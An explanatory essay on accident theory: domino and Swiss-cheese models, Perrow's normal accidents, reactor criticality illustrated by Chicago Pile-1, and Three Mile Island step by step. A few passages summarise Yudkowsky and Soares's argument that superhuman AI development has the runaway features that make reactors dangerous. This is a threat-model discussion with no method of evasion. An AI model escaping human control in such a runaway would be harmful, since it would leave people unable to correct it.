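# How speed, narrow margins, self-amplification and complications combine to cause accidents in tightly coupled systems

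## What a system accident is, and how accidents used to be explained

A system accident is an accident caused by interactions among several failures, any one of which people could have managed alone. The American sociologist Charles Perrow coined the term. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he also called such events "normal" because he thought some technologies would occasionally produce them however carefully people ran the systems. The early examples came from nuclear reactors and chemical plants, and later writers have looked for the same pattern in power grids, financial markets, cloud computing and artificial intelligence. They focus on a few design features that may do little harm unless they are combined: the process runs faster than anyone can respond, the safe range is narrow, deviations amplify themselves, and there are side effects the designers did not plan for.

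### The vocabulary

The International Labour Organization's *Theory of Accident Causes* (2011) defines accidents as unplanned occurrences that result in injury, death, lost production or property damage. *Preventing slips, overruns, and cancellations*, a paper on failed engineering projects, adopts a definition of accidents as undesired and unplanned but "not necessarily unexpected". Perrow similarly expected accidents to happen even though nobody could predict the exact course each would take.

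A hazard comes before an accident. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, the engineer Nancy Leveson (2026) defines a hazardous state as one that can lead to a loss under some conditions, and gives a runaway reaction in a chemical plant as an example. A car that follows another too closely is also in a hazardous state, though it usually doesn't crash because the car in front doesn't brake hard.

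A component fails when it does not do what its specification requires, as when a tyre bursts. If the burst tyre puts the car in a ditch, that is a component failure accident. It is still one if the failure spreads from part to part in a sequence that an engineer could have foreseen. Perrow's system accident requires several failures that interact in a way nobody anticipated. Leveson also applies the term to accidents in which no part failed, and much of her criticism of older safety engineering is based on those cases.

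Coupling is the degree to which a change in one part of a system reaches the others. In a tightly coupled system it reaches them quickly, with little slack, delay or substitution to stop it. Cars on a crowded motorway are tightly coupled. When one driver brakes hard, the driver behind has to brake within a second or two, and so does the next, and one late reaction may cause a pile-up. The same cars spread along a country road are loosely coupled, so one driver can stop to look at a map without affecting the others.

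The motorway example also illustrates margin, the distance between the normal operating point and the point where harm or runaway begins. Response time is the time needed to notice a deviation, decide, act, and have the action take effect. A margin is large enough only if the response can take effect before the margin is used up. At 108 kilometres an hour a car covers 30 metres every second, so a driver who needs a second and a half to react has used 45 metres before the car starts to slow. If both cars then brake equally hard, a gap of 50 metres is enough, but a gap of 20 metres is 25 metres too short and ends in a collision, however good the brakes are.

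Interactive complexity means that a system's parts can affect each other in ways that are unplanned, unfamiliar or hidden from the people in charge. It often occurs together with tight coupling, but it is a separate property. For example, the water in a shower can turn scalding when somebody downstairs flushes a toilet, because both draw from the same cold-water pipe. The pipe is hidden inside the wall, and neither person was thinking about it.

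Feedback means that the result of a process influences the process itself. Negative feedback shrinks deviations. A thermostat, for example, turns the heating on when the room cools and off when it warms. This works well only if the heating responds fast enough; with slow radiators, the room overshoots the set temperature. Positive feedback makes a deviation grow, whether or not the growth is desirable. When a microphone stands too near its own loudspeaker, it picks up a small sound, the loudspeaker plays it back louder, and the microphone picks it up again. The sound builds to a howl, growing until the amplifier reaches its maximum output.

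### Dominoes and chains of events

The oldest of the influential accident models is that of H. W. Heinrich, an assistant superintendent at Travelers Insurance who published a book on industrial accidents in 1931. According to Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation*, he reviewed 75,000 cases of injury and illness for the book, 63,000 of them from plant managers and the rest from insurance records. His first axiom was that an injury "invariably results from a completed sequence of factors". He pictured five factors as a row of dominoes, each knocking over the next: ancestry and social environment, fault of the person, an unsafe act or a mechanical or physical hazard, the accident, and the injury.

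Removing any one domino therefore prevents the injury, and Heinrich advised removing the third. He attributed 88 per cent of accidents to unsafe acts of people, so a safety manager who followed his advice would guard the machines but focus on watching, training and correcting the workforce. Wong and Pawlicki (2025) point out in *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* that every domino after the first is mainly about the person, which suited an age of standardised factory work. Although Heinrich had read insurance files, the ILO notes that he provided no data for the domino theory itself, and it treats the theory as a starting point for discussion.

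Engineers kept the idea that accidents happen in a sequence but dropped ancestry as a cause. In a chain-of-events model, each event triggers the next, sometimes along several branches, and the last event is the loss. Suppose that damp corrodes a steel tank until ordinary pressure bursts it and fragments hit a worker. Engineers could prevent the injury by keeping the tank dry, choosing a metal that resists corrosion, lowering the pressure or putting a screen between the tank and the people. Leveson and Stephanopoulos reproduce a chain-of-events diagram of a tank rupture, with the standard engineering fix noted beside each event. In general, engineers try to remove an event or require so many conditions at once that the sequence becomes very unlikely. This is why they favor stronger parts and redundancy, meaning spare parts that take over when the first ones fail.

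In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), Leveson grants that chain models work well for simple systems and for losses that begin with a broken physical part, but she objects that the chain depends on who draws it. In 1995 the pilot of an American Airlines Boeing 757 approaching Cali, Colombia, was cleared for an approach by way of a radio beacon called Rozo. He typed R, Rozo's identifier on the paper chart, into the flight computer. In the computer R meant Romeo, a beacon near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards the mountains and crashed. Nobody disputes these events, but Leveson lists seven ways to explain the link between them, including pilot error, a crew that skipped its cross-check, an airline that had not warned its pilots about duplicate identifiers, a computer that gave no sign that the chosen beacon was not the nearest, and the lack of any international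 standard for such databases. Any one of these explanations completes the chain, so an investigator who wants somebody to blame can stop at pilot error, even though preventing the next crash requires all seven.

### Reason's Swiss cheese

James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, began by studying everyday slips, such as the time he spooned cat food into the teapot while a hungry cat howled. By the 1980s a run of disasters had shifted his attention from individuals to organisations. In 1987 he and the nuclear engineer John Wreathall sketched a new model of accidents on a napkin in a pub. Wreathall drew overlapping planes and Reason added the holes. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) tells this story and credits the comparison with Swiss cheese to Rob Lee, an Australian air-safety investigator.

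*Human error* (Reason, 2000), a short article for doctors, presents the version that became famous. Several layers of defence stand between a hazard and its possible victims: alarms and automatic shutdowns, people such as surgeons and control-room operators, and procedures. Each layer has holes, like a slice of Swiss cheese, but these holes keep opening, shutting and moving. A single hole seldom does any harm, but when holes in many layers briefly line up, the hazard passes through them all and causes harm.

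Reason says the holes have two causes. Active failures are the slips, mistakes and rule-breaking of people in direct contact with the patient or the machine, and their effect is usually brief. Latent conditions come from decisions by designers, managers and writers of procedures, and can lie dormant for years. When a nurse on a short-staffed ward picks up the wrong drug because two packages look nearly identical, the mistake is an active failure, and the staffing and packaging are latent conditions. Reason compares active failures to mosquitoes, which keep coming however many are swatted, and recommends building better defences and draining the swamps, which stand for the latent conditions. Wong and Pawlicki also see a practical reason to address latent conditions, because a single one, such as a flaw in a training programme, can produce many different errors at the front line.

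Heinrich attributed 88 per cent of accidents to unsafe acts, whereas Reason cites a finding that about 90 per cent of quality lapses in aviation maintenance were blameless. The figures measure different things, and an act can be both unsafe and blameless, but a manager would respond to each figure differently.

In this picture, if three barriers each fail once in a hundred times, and fail independently, all three fail together once in a million. A fourth barrier that is equally reliable and independent would make it once in a hundred million. These figures no longer hold if a single event can disable several barriers. In 1988 Reason proposed that a more complex system can hold more latent faults, but also that a simple system with poor defences is more vulnerable than a complex one with good defences. Perrow's followers have good reason to contest the second claim, because the defences are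 themselves extra parts that can interact.

Leveson has called Reason's Swiss cheese model Heinrich's dominoes with different terminology. Erik Hollnagel, another safety researcher, classes it as a "complex linear" model, which allows for many causes but has them add up along a line, with no room for effects that alter their own causes. Larouzee and Le Coze reply that such critics look only at the simplified drawing of 2000. A version from 1995 had two-way arrows for feedback, and all the versions extend up to senior management. Their reply is a fair defence of Reason, but a weaker defence of the drawing that people actually use. Larouzee and Le Coze also report a survey by Perneger (2005) of health professionals who felt at ease with the model. Only 30 per cent of them identified an active error as one of the holes, and few chose adding a barrier as a way to make the system safer.

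### An accident in which nothing breaks

Imagine a small brewery. Fermenting beer gives off carbon dioxide, which can suffocate people, so a sensor in the cellar starts an extractor fan whenever the gas rises above a set level. Fresh air comes in through a vent in the outer wall. A frost controller shuts this vent when the outside temperature falls below zero, to keep the pipes from freezing. A gas boiler stands in the next room, behind an ill-fitting door, and its fumes rise up a flue.

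One freezing night the beer ferments strongly, and the sensor starts the fan. The frost controller has shut the vent, so the fan pulls its air from the boiler room, and the suction draws the boiler's fumes back down the flue. The brewer comes in, sees a normal carbon dioxide reading, and collapses from carbon monoxide poisoning.

Every part worked as specified. An investigator following Heinrich would look for an unsafe act, but the brewer had only walked into his own cellar. An investigator using the Swiss cheese model would look for a barrier with a hole in it, but the fan and the frost controller were both intact barriers against different dangers, and together they produced the accident. The usual remedies would not help, because a more reliable fan would still cause the accident and a second fan would pull harder on the flue. A rule that the fan cannot run with the vent shut would have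 helped, as would a boiler with its own sealed air supply, but nobody would arrive at either by inspecting the parts one at a time.

Reason counts design deficiencies as latent conditions, so the brewery had one by his definition. It was easy to identify after the accident but hard to see beforehand, because the fan, the vent and the boiler were each good and were deficient only in combination. The Swiss cheese model offers no method for recognizing such a combination in advance.

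Leveson describes a real accident of this type, which the chemical engineer Trevor Kletz reported in 1982. A computer at a chemical plant in England controlled the flow of catalyst into a reactor and the flow of cooling water to its condenser. The programmers had been told that if a fault occurred anywhere in the plant, the computer should sound an alarm and leave all its controls as they were. When the computer received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil, it sounded the alarm and froze the controls. By coincidence, it had just added catalyst and had only begun to increase the cooling water. The water flow therefore stayed low, the reactor overheated, and the relief valve discharged the contents into the air. The software did exactly what the programmers had intended, and although the low oil was arguably a fault, the gearbox did not cause the reactor to overheat.

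Leveson concludes that reliability and safety are separate properties. An engineer can test a valve on a bench to determine how reliably it will meet its specification, but cannot judge whether it is safe without knowing what plant it will be used in. Leveson still counts component failures among the causes of many losses.

### Four later accounts and where they part

Four accounts are meant to explain such cases better. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who write about the dangers of advanced AI, start from speed, narrow margins, self-amplification and complications. Perrow's normal accident theory starts from interactive complexity and tight coupling. Leveson treats safety as a problem of control, in which people and machines have to use what they know about the state of a process to keep it within limits. Organisational theorists look at the people who run the technology. Some study organisations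 that handle dangerous equipment with remarkably few accidents, and others study how an organisation slides into danger by small steps that each seemed reasonable.

Such accounts can be used together, and SINTEF, a Norwegian research organisation, has applied several of them to the same train collision and the same offshore gas blow-out. They still lead to different recommendations. If the cause lies in the design, as Perrow mostly held, then better management achieves little and some technologies may not be worth having. If it lies in the organisation, the same reactor may be dangerous when one company runs it and acceptable when another does. Behind this disagreement is a dispute over whether anyone can prevent system accidents or only make them rarer. Researchers on high reliability point to aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which went for years with almost no catastrophic failures.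 A follower of Perrow may answer that a few good years are too short a period to judge the risk of a rare accident. The accounts also differ on added safeguards, since a safeguard blocks some paths to disaster but, like the brewery's fan, may open another.

The least settled question is whether any of this applies to AI. Leveson expects AI in process control to make work harder for operators, who already supervise automation whose state they may misread. Yudkowsky and Soares make the much larger claim that AI development itself has the features that make a reactor dangerous.

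## Speed, narrow margins, self-amplification and complications

Yudkowsky and Soares take their four features from nuclear reactors. They describe these features in "A Cursed Problem", chapter 10 of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book that calls for a treaty restricting research on superhuman AI. The chapter is partly about what makes some engineering problems harder than others. Yudkowsky and Soares call these sources of difficulty "curses", and Adler notes in his review of the book that they draw them from space probes as well as reactors. In a later post, *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), Yudkowsky lists "rapidity" and "narrow margins" among the curses.

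The reaction in a reactor can be fast because neutrons can complete a round of it in a thousandth of a second or less. The margin is narrow because a change of 0.65 per cent in a single number separates a controllable reaction from one too fast for any human to respond to. The reaction amplifies itself because every fission releases neutrons that can cause more fissions. Heat, steam and the by-products of fission add complications because they all alter that same number, and some of them matter only at high power.

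### How a chain reaction grows

When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases two or three neutrons. Each may escape, disappear into some other material, or split another nucleus. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. If k is 0.9, a hundred fissions cause ninety, those ninety cause eighty-one, and the reaction dies out. Counting the first one, each fission leads to a total of

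1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k)

fissions. That is 10 when k is 0.9, 100 when k is 0.99 and 1,000 when k is 0.999.

A few nuclei in a heap of uranium are always splitting spontaneously and releasing neutrons. As long as k is below 1, the heap multiplies this supply of neutrons by 1/(1 − k), and the neutron count then levels off. Somebody who knew nothing about neutrons and kept adding layers would see the count settle at a higher level each time, and might expect it to settle again after the next layer. A physicist would plot the reciprocal of each reading, which is proportional to 1 − k and so falls towards zero as k approaches 1. Extending a line through the early points shows roughly how many more layers can be added before k reaches 1.

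Above 1 the sum has no limit and the formula no longer applies. After n rounds, one fission has become kⁿ fissions, which is exponential growth. A convenient measure of its pace is the e-folding time T, in which the reaction grows by a factor of e, or about 2.72. If a round lasts ℓ seconds and k is only slightly above 1, then

T = ℓ/(k − 1)

and each doubling takes 0.69 T. Suppose the output can rise M-fold before something melts or bursts. M is the headroom factor, and the reaction uses it up in

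time available = T ln M

where ln is the natural logarithm. The people in charge can prevent harm only if this time is longer than their response time.

Extra headroom adds little time because the time to respond grows only with the logarithm of the headroom. A plant that can withstand a thousandfold rise instead of a tenfold one has a hundred times the headroom but only three times as long to respond. Slowing the growth to a third of its rate would also triple the response time.

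A limit on an exponential process protects people only if the process reaches that limit before doing harm. In *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an essay on the book's website, a character objects that no exponential process goes on for ever, and Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a bullet also has a maximum speed. A heap of uranium does stop heating eventually, but perhaps only after it has melted.

### Chicago Pile-1

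On 2 December 1942, the physicist Enrico Fermi and his team deliberately raised k above 1 in a rackets court under the stands of a University of Chicago sports field. Their reactor, Chicago Pile-1, was a pile of 45,000 graphite blocks weighing 330 tonnes in total, with 4.9 tonnes of uranium metal and 41 tonnes of uranium dioxide. The graphite slowed the neutrons, which made them much more likely to split uranium. Rods covered with cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, kept k below 1 until the team pulled them out.

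By later standards, the arrangements were alarming. High-school dropouts waiting for the draft had stacked the bricks. The American Physical Society notes that the pile had no radiation shielding and no cooling system. It had an envelope of grey balloon cloth instead of a steel vessel, and the International Atomic Energy Agency describes the envelope as open on one side. Arthur Compton, the professor who hosted the project, had avoided asking the university's president for permission because the president would have had to refuse. James Conant, who chaired the National Defense Research Committee, reportedly turned white when he heard the details.

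Before the last rod came out another twelve inches, Fermi told the others that this time the readings would climb without leveling off. The value of k was 1.0006, a figure the Nuclear Museum also gives, and the radioactivity doubled every two minutes. In Atomic Archive's *The Curve is Exponential*, Fermi announces that the reaction is sustaining itself and 28 minutes later calls for a rod nicknamed Zip, which stops it abruptly. The radioactivity doubled fourteen times in those 28 minutes, which multiplied it by 16,384, hence the "around 16,000" that Yudkowsky and Soares give for the increase. Even then, the pile was producing only about half a watt.

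Physics Today's *First self-sustaining nuclear reactor* (2015) gives a different duration, 4.5 minutes of critical operation at about half a watt. This may cover only the end of the run, when output was near its peak. Doubling every two minutes for 4.5 minutes would have increased output less than fivefold, so the 16,000-fold increase depends on the longer duration being correct.

A doubling time of two minutes means that T is 173 seconds. With tenfold headroom, the time available is 173 × 2.3 seconds, or over six and a half minutes. One of the team, Norman Hilberry, stood by with an axe to cut a rope and drop an emergency rod into the pile. At that rate of growth, he would have had enough time even if the axe had been in another building. According to Argonne National Laboratory, he later said he "felt silly as hell", since everybody was confident that the science was right.

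### Prompt and delayed neutrons

At k = 1.0006, a 16,000-fold increase takes roughly 16,000 rounds of fission. The increase took 28 minutes, so each round averaged about a tenth of a second. But a neutron in a graphite pile usually causes a fission or is lost within about a thousandth of a second, so the reaction apparently should have been a hundred times faster.

The reason is that a few of the neutrons arrive late. In uranium-235, the isotope that does most of the splitting, about 99.35 per cent of the neutrons come out at the moment of fission, and physicists call them prompt neutrons. The other 0.65 per cent, the delayed neutrons, come from fragments of the split nucleus as those fragments decay, typically seconds later and sometimes more than a minute later. The average delay is about 13 seconds. An average round therefore lasts

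0.9935 × 0.001 + 0.0065 × 13 ≈ 0.086 seconds

which is close to the tenth of a second that the Chicago figures imply, given how heavily rounded they are. Fewer than one neutron in a hundred accounts for nearly all the waiting.

The delayed neutrons slow the reaction only while it cannot grow without them. At k = 1.0006, the prompt neutrons from each fission cause 1.0006 × 0.9935 = 0.9941 new fissions. Because that is less than 1, the reaction would die out without the delayed neutrons, and it can grow only once they arrive. Once k passes 1/0.9935, or about 1.0065, the prompt neutrons alone are enough to make the reaction grow. Physicists call this point prompt criticality, and beyond it the delayed neutrons no longer slow the growth.

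The narrow margin is therefore the distance from k = 1, where a reactor runs steadily, to k = 1.0065. Its width depends on the fuel, and with plutonium it is only about a third as wide. Fermi ran his pile at k = 1.0006, which used less than a tenth of the margin. If every neutron had been prompt, the pile would have had an e-folding time of 1.7 seconds at that k and grown 16,000-fold in sixteen seconds.

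### Why the features do more together

Suppose that some complication raises k by 0.7 of a percentage point. How much harm this does depends on where k was before.

| k before | k after | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.980 | 0.987 | The output levels off at 77 times the natural trickle of fissions instead of 50 times |
| 0.990 | 0.997 | The output levels off at 333 times the trickle instead of 100 times |
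| 1.0006 | 1.0076 | A tenfold rise takes just over one second instead of more than six minutes |

In a pile running at 1.0006, the extra 0.7 per cent carries k past prompt criticality. If a prompt neutron lasts a thousandth of a second, the e-folding time drops from nearly three minutes to about half a second. Suppose the man with the axe needs two seconds to see the needle jump, swing, and let the rod fall. In that time the output rises nearly fiftyfold, compared with about 1 per cent before the complication, so it exceeds the tenfold headroom before the rod arrives.

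Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a larger surprise that raises k from 1.0006 to 1.02. The e-folding time would then be less than a tenth of a second. Even if it were a full tenth of a second, growth would use up a tenfold margin in 0.23 seconds, about as long as a person takes to react to a flash of light.

Scoring the four dangers separately and adding up the scores would miss how they combined. The complication was small and would have been harmless in a heap with k at 0.98. It was disastrous at 1.0006 because it was larger than the remaining margin. Crossing the margin removed the delay that had kept the reaction slow, and the self-amplifying reaction, now at full speed, used up the headroom before anyone could respond.

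Engineers can break this combination by giving the reactor a stabilising feedback, so that heat lowers k. If every tripling of the output lowered k by half a percentage point, the first tripling would bring k back below prompt criticality, and growth would stop after a rise of about fivefold, well within the headroom. The feedback would have to act at once, though, because one that took two seconds would be no faster than the axe.

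A faster shutdown also works. An automatic rod that took half a second would stop the rise before output had tripled. But with k at 1.02, output would rise several hundredfold before the same rod acted, so the designers would need some idea of how far k might unexpectedly rise.

A wider margin would also help. If 2 per cent of the neutrons were delayed instead of 0.65 per cent, k = 1.0076 would be well short of prompt criticality, and a tenfold rise would take nearly half a minute. Engineers cannot change how uranium decays, but they can widen the margin in practice by limiting how far any single rod or fault can raise k.

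Feedback can also speed up self-amplification. Hackaday's *The Soviet RBMK Reactor* (2021) explains that in the type of reactor used at Chernobyl, boiling removed water that had been absorbing neutrons, without changing the moderating effect. More heat therefore made more steam, which raised k. The output of such a reactor can grow faster than exponentially because the growth rate is rising too.

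Yudkowsky gives another example in a footnote to *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*. He writes that a nuclear engineer would refuse a request for a reactor with plain water as its only neutron absorber. Water would be a slow control, because operators cannot add or remove much of it as quickly as they can drop a rod. It would also bring complications. Water absorbs neutrons, which lowers k, but it also slows them, which raises k. It turns to vapour as the reactor heats up, and it carries heat away, so changing the flow to adjust k also changes the temperature.

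### Understanding, procedure and Castle Bravo

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude from Chicago that disaster "was avoided by understanding, not by safety theater". By safety theater they mean visible measures such as inspectors, thick handbooks and credentials for the people who stack the bricks.

The slogan has a good argument behind it. If nobody at the same pile had known about neutrons, inspectors could still have checked that certified workers laid every brick correctly, but their handbook would not have mentioned k. Under a cautious rule to add one layer at a time and stop if the heap failed to settle, they would have approved every layer until k passed 1. They would then have had minutes or a fraction of a second to stop the reaction, depending on how far the last layer had raised k, and they would not have known that this mattered. Fermi knew what to measure, how the reading would change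 next and how far he could safely go.

However, the pile had more conventional protection than the story suggests, including several cadmium rods, one of them for emergencies, and a man with an axe. These were procedures too, and they were useful because Fermi understood what they had to control. Yudkowsky and Soares also mention under-moderation, a design in which overheating slows the chain reaction. This can have made little difference that day, because half a watt for a few minutes warms hundreds of tonnes of graphite and uranium by far less than a thousandth of a degree. In practice, the pile was safe because Fermi left most of the margin unused and kept the output tiny.

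Experts can also be wrong without knowing it. In March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll. Its fusion fuel contained two isotopes of lithium. The designers knew that lithium-6 would produce material for the fusion reaction, and they expected lithium-7 to be inert. But the explosion's very fast neutrons broke up the lithium-7 as well, which supplied more fuel, and the yield was three times what the designers had predicted.

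Castle Bravo is an example of a complication that nobody predicted and that appeared only under the conditions of the real detonation. Because it was a bomb, nobody lost control of a process that was supposed to run steadily. Its designers were specialists, and more paperwork would hardly have helped them.

Yudkowsky and Soares write that even Fermi, the hero of their account, could have been wrong. If some unknown effect had set in as the neutrons multiplied 16,000-fold, America might now have a "Chicago Exclusion Zone". They claim only that his understanding proved good enough, not that he acted fully responsibly. They add that he avoided many of the complications that appear in reactors powerful enough to be profitable by running the pile at such a low output. This was a precaution against the limits of his own theory.

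Louis Slotin's death shows that understanding a danger is not enough by itself to prevent an accident. In May 1946 Slotin, a Los Alamos physicist with long experience of criticality experiments, was lowering half of a beryllium shell over a plutonium core and using a screwdriver to keep the shell from closing. The screwdriver slipped, and the core passed prompt criticality. Slotin knocked the shell away, but he died of radiation sickness nine days later. He knew what would happen if the shell closed, but a simple rule against holding it open by hand would have saved him. After his death, the laboratory switched to remote control for such work.

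So the Chicago story supports a more modest claim than the slogan. Only people who understand a process can write good rules for it, and they still need those rules themselves. One successful experiment also cannot show how often confident physicists are right.

### How far the reactor model reaches

The model is based only on nuclear technology, and few other technologies have one number that sums up so much of their behaviour. Adler points out that nuclear scientists know the exact multiplication rate at which a reaction grows out of control, and that nobody knows the comparable threshold for AI. Without such a number, the formulas cannot be used, although it still makes sense to compare the speed of a process with the speed of the response. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post proposed a more general version, in which a system fails when it goes off course faster than its controller can correct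 it. This version is easier to apply to other systems but predicts less, because it does not specify the threshold.

The four features together describe one kind of accident, the runaway, and leave out many others. One of the others is the loss of Mars Observer, an example in *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*. NASA lost the space probe in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. Investigators' best guess was that fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked past a valve and built up in the feed lines over eleven months, then exploded when the engine restarted. Ground tests had not reproduced eleven months in weightlessness. This was a complication, but the build-up was slow and did not amplify itself. Yudkowsky attributes the loss to a different curse, novelty.

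The book is also a work of advocacy, so Yudkowsky and Soares have a reason to choose a frightening example. Transformer's *Book Review* calls the five pages on reactors and Chernobyl "particularly misplaced", but that is a complaint about how the book uses its space, not about the physics. The arithmetic is easy to check, though the wording is more open to criticism. Yudkowsky and Soares write that a reactor pushed 0.65 per cent further "explodes", but crossing prompt criticality produces a surge of heat, not a nuclear bomb's explosion. The surge can burst the fuel and flash water into steam, or it may do no damage.

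TRIGA research reactors, which universities have used since the late 1950s, show that the surge can be harmless. In the versions built for pulsing, operators deliberately raise k past prompt criticality by ejecting a control rod from the core. The fuel heats up within milliseconds, which lowers k and ends the pulse without intervention. The reaction is still fast and the margin in k is still narrow, but the stabilising feedback acts faster than the reaction grows and faster than operators could respond.

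Ordinary power reactors rely on gentler versions of the same principle. Most of them use water both to cool the fuel and to slow the neutrons. If the water boils, there is less to slow the neutrons, so k falls. Uranium-238, which makes up most of the fuel, also absorbs more neutrons almost immediately as it gets hotter. Most reactors in service are therefore self-stabilising against the runaway that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, though a large enough rise in k could still damage one before the feedback stopped it.

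Yudkowsky and Soares could fairly reply that this supports them, because engineers used their understanding of the physics to build in the feedback. Still, a technology can have a fast, self-amplifying process at its core without the whole plant being prone to run away. Anyone applying the model elsewhere has to check which feedbacks are present, and how quickly they act, before concluding that a system has the combination.

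A self-stabilising reactor can still overheat after the chain reaction stops, because the fragments of split nuclei go on producing heat. Without cooling, the core can melt hours later. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the chain reaction shut down within seconds, as the designers had intended, but part of the core melted over the next few hours. The operators had far longer than Hilberry's six minutes, but they did not know what was happening inside the reactor.

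## Normal accident theory: complexity and tight coupling

Perrow built his theory on the accident at Three Mile Island. A government commission had asked him to help investigate it, although, according to IEEE Spectrum's *A Career That's No Accident*, he had never thought about industrial accidents. Investigators at the time usually looked for a faulty machine or a careless operator. Perrow read the reports and concluded that the accident resulted from the way the plant's parts affected one another. He first made the argument in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) and expanded it in his 1984 book, which he revised in 1999.

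Perrow starts from the premise that nothing people build is perfect. In the revised *Normal Accidents* (1999), he lists six things that can go wrong: design, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies and materials, and the environment. Engineers therefore add backups, buffers and alarms. These usually cope well with one failure at a time, but much less well with a system accident, in which an unforeseen combination of failures may bypass them and confuse the operators.

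The argument rests partly on how many ways parts can fail together. Operators at Three Mile Island testified that the plant had one or two thousand valves. A thousand valves make about half a million pairs and 166 million groups of three. Nearly all of those combinations are harmless, but nobody can check them all, and valves are only one kind of part. Perrow notes that nuclear operators trained only for accidents that the designers had anticipated, generally with one main cause, because the possible accidents with several causes are almost unlimited. Better parts and training make individual failures rarer, and therefore harmful combinations too, but in his view they cannot eliminate such combinations.

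### Complex and linear interactions

Perrow calls an interaction linear if it belongs to the normal production sequence. He treats an interaction outside that sequence as equally manageable if people can foresee it. For example, a crane operator knows what would happen if the crane dropped its load on a boiler, so he avoids swinging loads over the boiler where he can. Complex interactions are unplanned, unfamiliar or hidden. They include connections that designers intended but people use so seldom that they have forgotten them.

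Perrow gives the example of the *Dauntless Colocotronis*, a tanker that scraped a sunken wreck in the Mississippi. Some charts showed the wreck in the wrong place, and it lay nearer the surface than they indicated. The gash happened to be where an oil tank adjoined the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, thinned in the heat, and leaked past the packing around a shaft into the engine room, where it evaporated and exploded. The crew, perhaps not realising that oil was burning, sprayed the fire with water, which spread it. The tank and the engine room were unrelated in the ship's design but interacted because they were close together.

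Proximity is one of eight signs of complexity in Perrow's encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* (2001), each with a linear counterpart:

| Complex systems | Linear systems |
|---|---|
| Parts stand close together | Parts stand apart |
| One part serves several others, so its failure affects them all | Each connection serves one purpose |
| Subsystems interconnect | Subsystems are separate |
| Few substitutes for parts, materials or people | Easy substitution |
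| Feedback loops | Few feedback loops |
| Many controls that affect one another | Separate controls, each with a single purpose |
| Operators infer the state of the process from indirect readings | Operators see it directly |
| People only partly understand the process | People understand it well |

Complex and linear systems differ in degree. Perrow says that most interactions are linear even in a complex system, and that even a linear system has an environment that can disturb several parts at once. He also does not equate complexity with advanced technology. For example, he classes fighter plane manufacturing as linear and universities as complex.

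### Coupling and the two-by-two chart

Perrow's list for coupling has six entries:

| Tight coupling | Loose coupling |
|---|---|
| The process cannot wait | The process can wait |
| Steps must follow a fixed order | The order can change |
| Only one method reaches the goal | Other methods are available |
| Little slack in supplies, equipment and staff | Slack is available |
| Buffers and backups exist only if designers provided them | People can also find some by luck |
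| Few substitutes, all planned in advance | People can find substitutes on the spot |

The last two entries concern improvisation. In a loosely coupled system, people can often improvise a remedy that nobody planned. Designers of a tightly coupled system have to plan remedies in advance, though an unplanned one is sometimes available by luck. At Three Mile Island, the staff kept coolant circulating with two pumps not designed to cool the core. One soon failed in the intense radiation, but the other ran for days.

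Because complexity and coupling vary separately, Perrow could plot systems on a chart with four cells. One example from each cell gives the idea:

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dam | Nuclear plant |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly line | University |

When part of a dam gives way, engineers understand what is happening but may be unable to stop it. A university has many unexpected interactions, and even values them, but it can replace an absent teacher, reorder its courses or reverse a bad decision. On an assembly line, a fault in the middle does not interact unexpectedly with a fault near the end. Of these four systems, only the nuclear plant has failures that people both don't understand and have little opportunity to contain.

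A technology's position on the chart can change. Perrow considers the jet engine more linear than the piston engine it replaced, and he says air traffic control became less tightly coupled once separation rules and narrow routes were feasible. He thinks most systems that begin both complex and tightly coupled are later made safer in this way. Some stay complex and tightly coupled because the design is more efficient. A chemical plant, for example, may use waste heat from one stage to warm another, which saves fuel but allows a problem in one stage to affect the other.

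### Three Mile Island, step by step

The Unit 2 reactor at Three Mile Island had two separate water circuits. The primary circuit carried heat away from the core in water kept under enough pressure to prevent boiling. The steam generators transferred this heat to water in the secondary circuit, which turned to steam and drove the turbine. A tank called the pressurizer, which held water with steam above it, kept the pressure in the primary circuit steady. The tank had a relief valve on top.

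Perrow counts four failures, three of which had happened before, and says the staff could easily have handled any one alone. He traces the start of the accident to a faulty check valve that probably let water into the equipment for cleaning the secondary circuit's water. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* says only that a mechanical or electrical fault stopped the main feedwater pumps at about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979. The steam generators stopped receiving water, and the turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically.

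Backup pumps should have taken over, but workers had closed two valves for a routine test and forgotten to reopen them, so no water got through. The steam generators in this design could boil dry in two or three minutes, compared with 15 or 30 in some other makers' reactors. Perrow treats this as tight coupling with a commercial purpose, since the design let the reactor keep running if the turbine stopped.

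Pressure in the primary circuit rose and the relief valve opened, as it should have. The third failure occurred when the pressure fell and the valve stuck open. The same type of valve had failed at least eleven times at other plants. The fourth failure was in the valve's indicator, which the utility had installed after an earlier malfunction. It showed only whether the valve had received a signal to close, but the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. The valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes, according to TMIA's *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, and more than a third of the coolant system's capacity escaped in the first 100 minutes.

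The operators had no instrument that measured the water level around the core. The designers had seen no need for one because the vessel was normally full, so the operators judged the level from the pressurizer. As the pressure fell, water in the core began turning to steam, which made that reading misleading because the level in the pressurizer rose while the core was losing water.

Emergency pumps had started injecting water automatically. But the operators had learned in training not to let the pressurizer fill completely, because a circuit without its steam cushion can suffer damaging pressure surges. When they saw the level climb, they cut the injection to about half. Steam in the coolant then made the main circulation pumps vibrate, so they switched those off as well. Both actions would have made sense if the core had been covered with water, but it was not. With less replacement water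 and then no circulation, it overheated.

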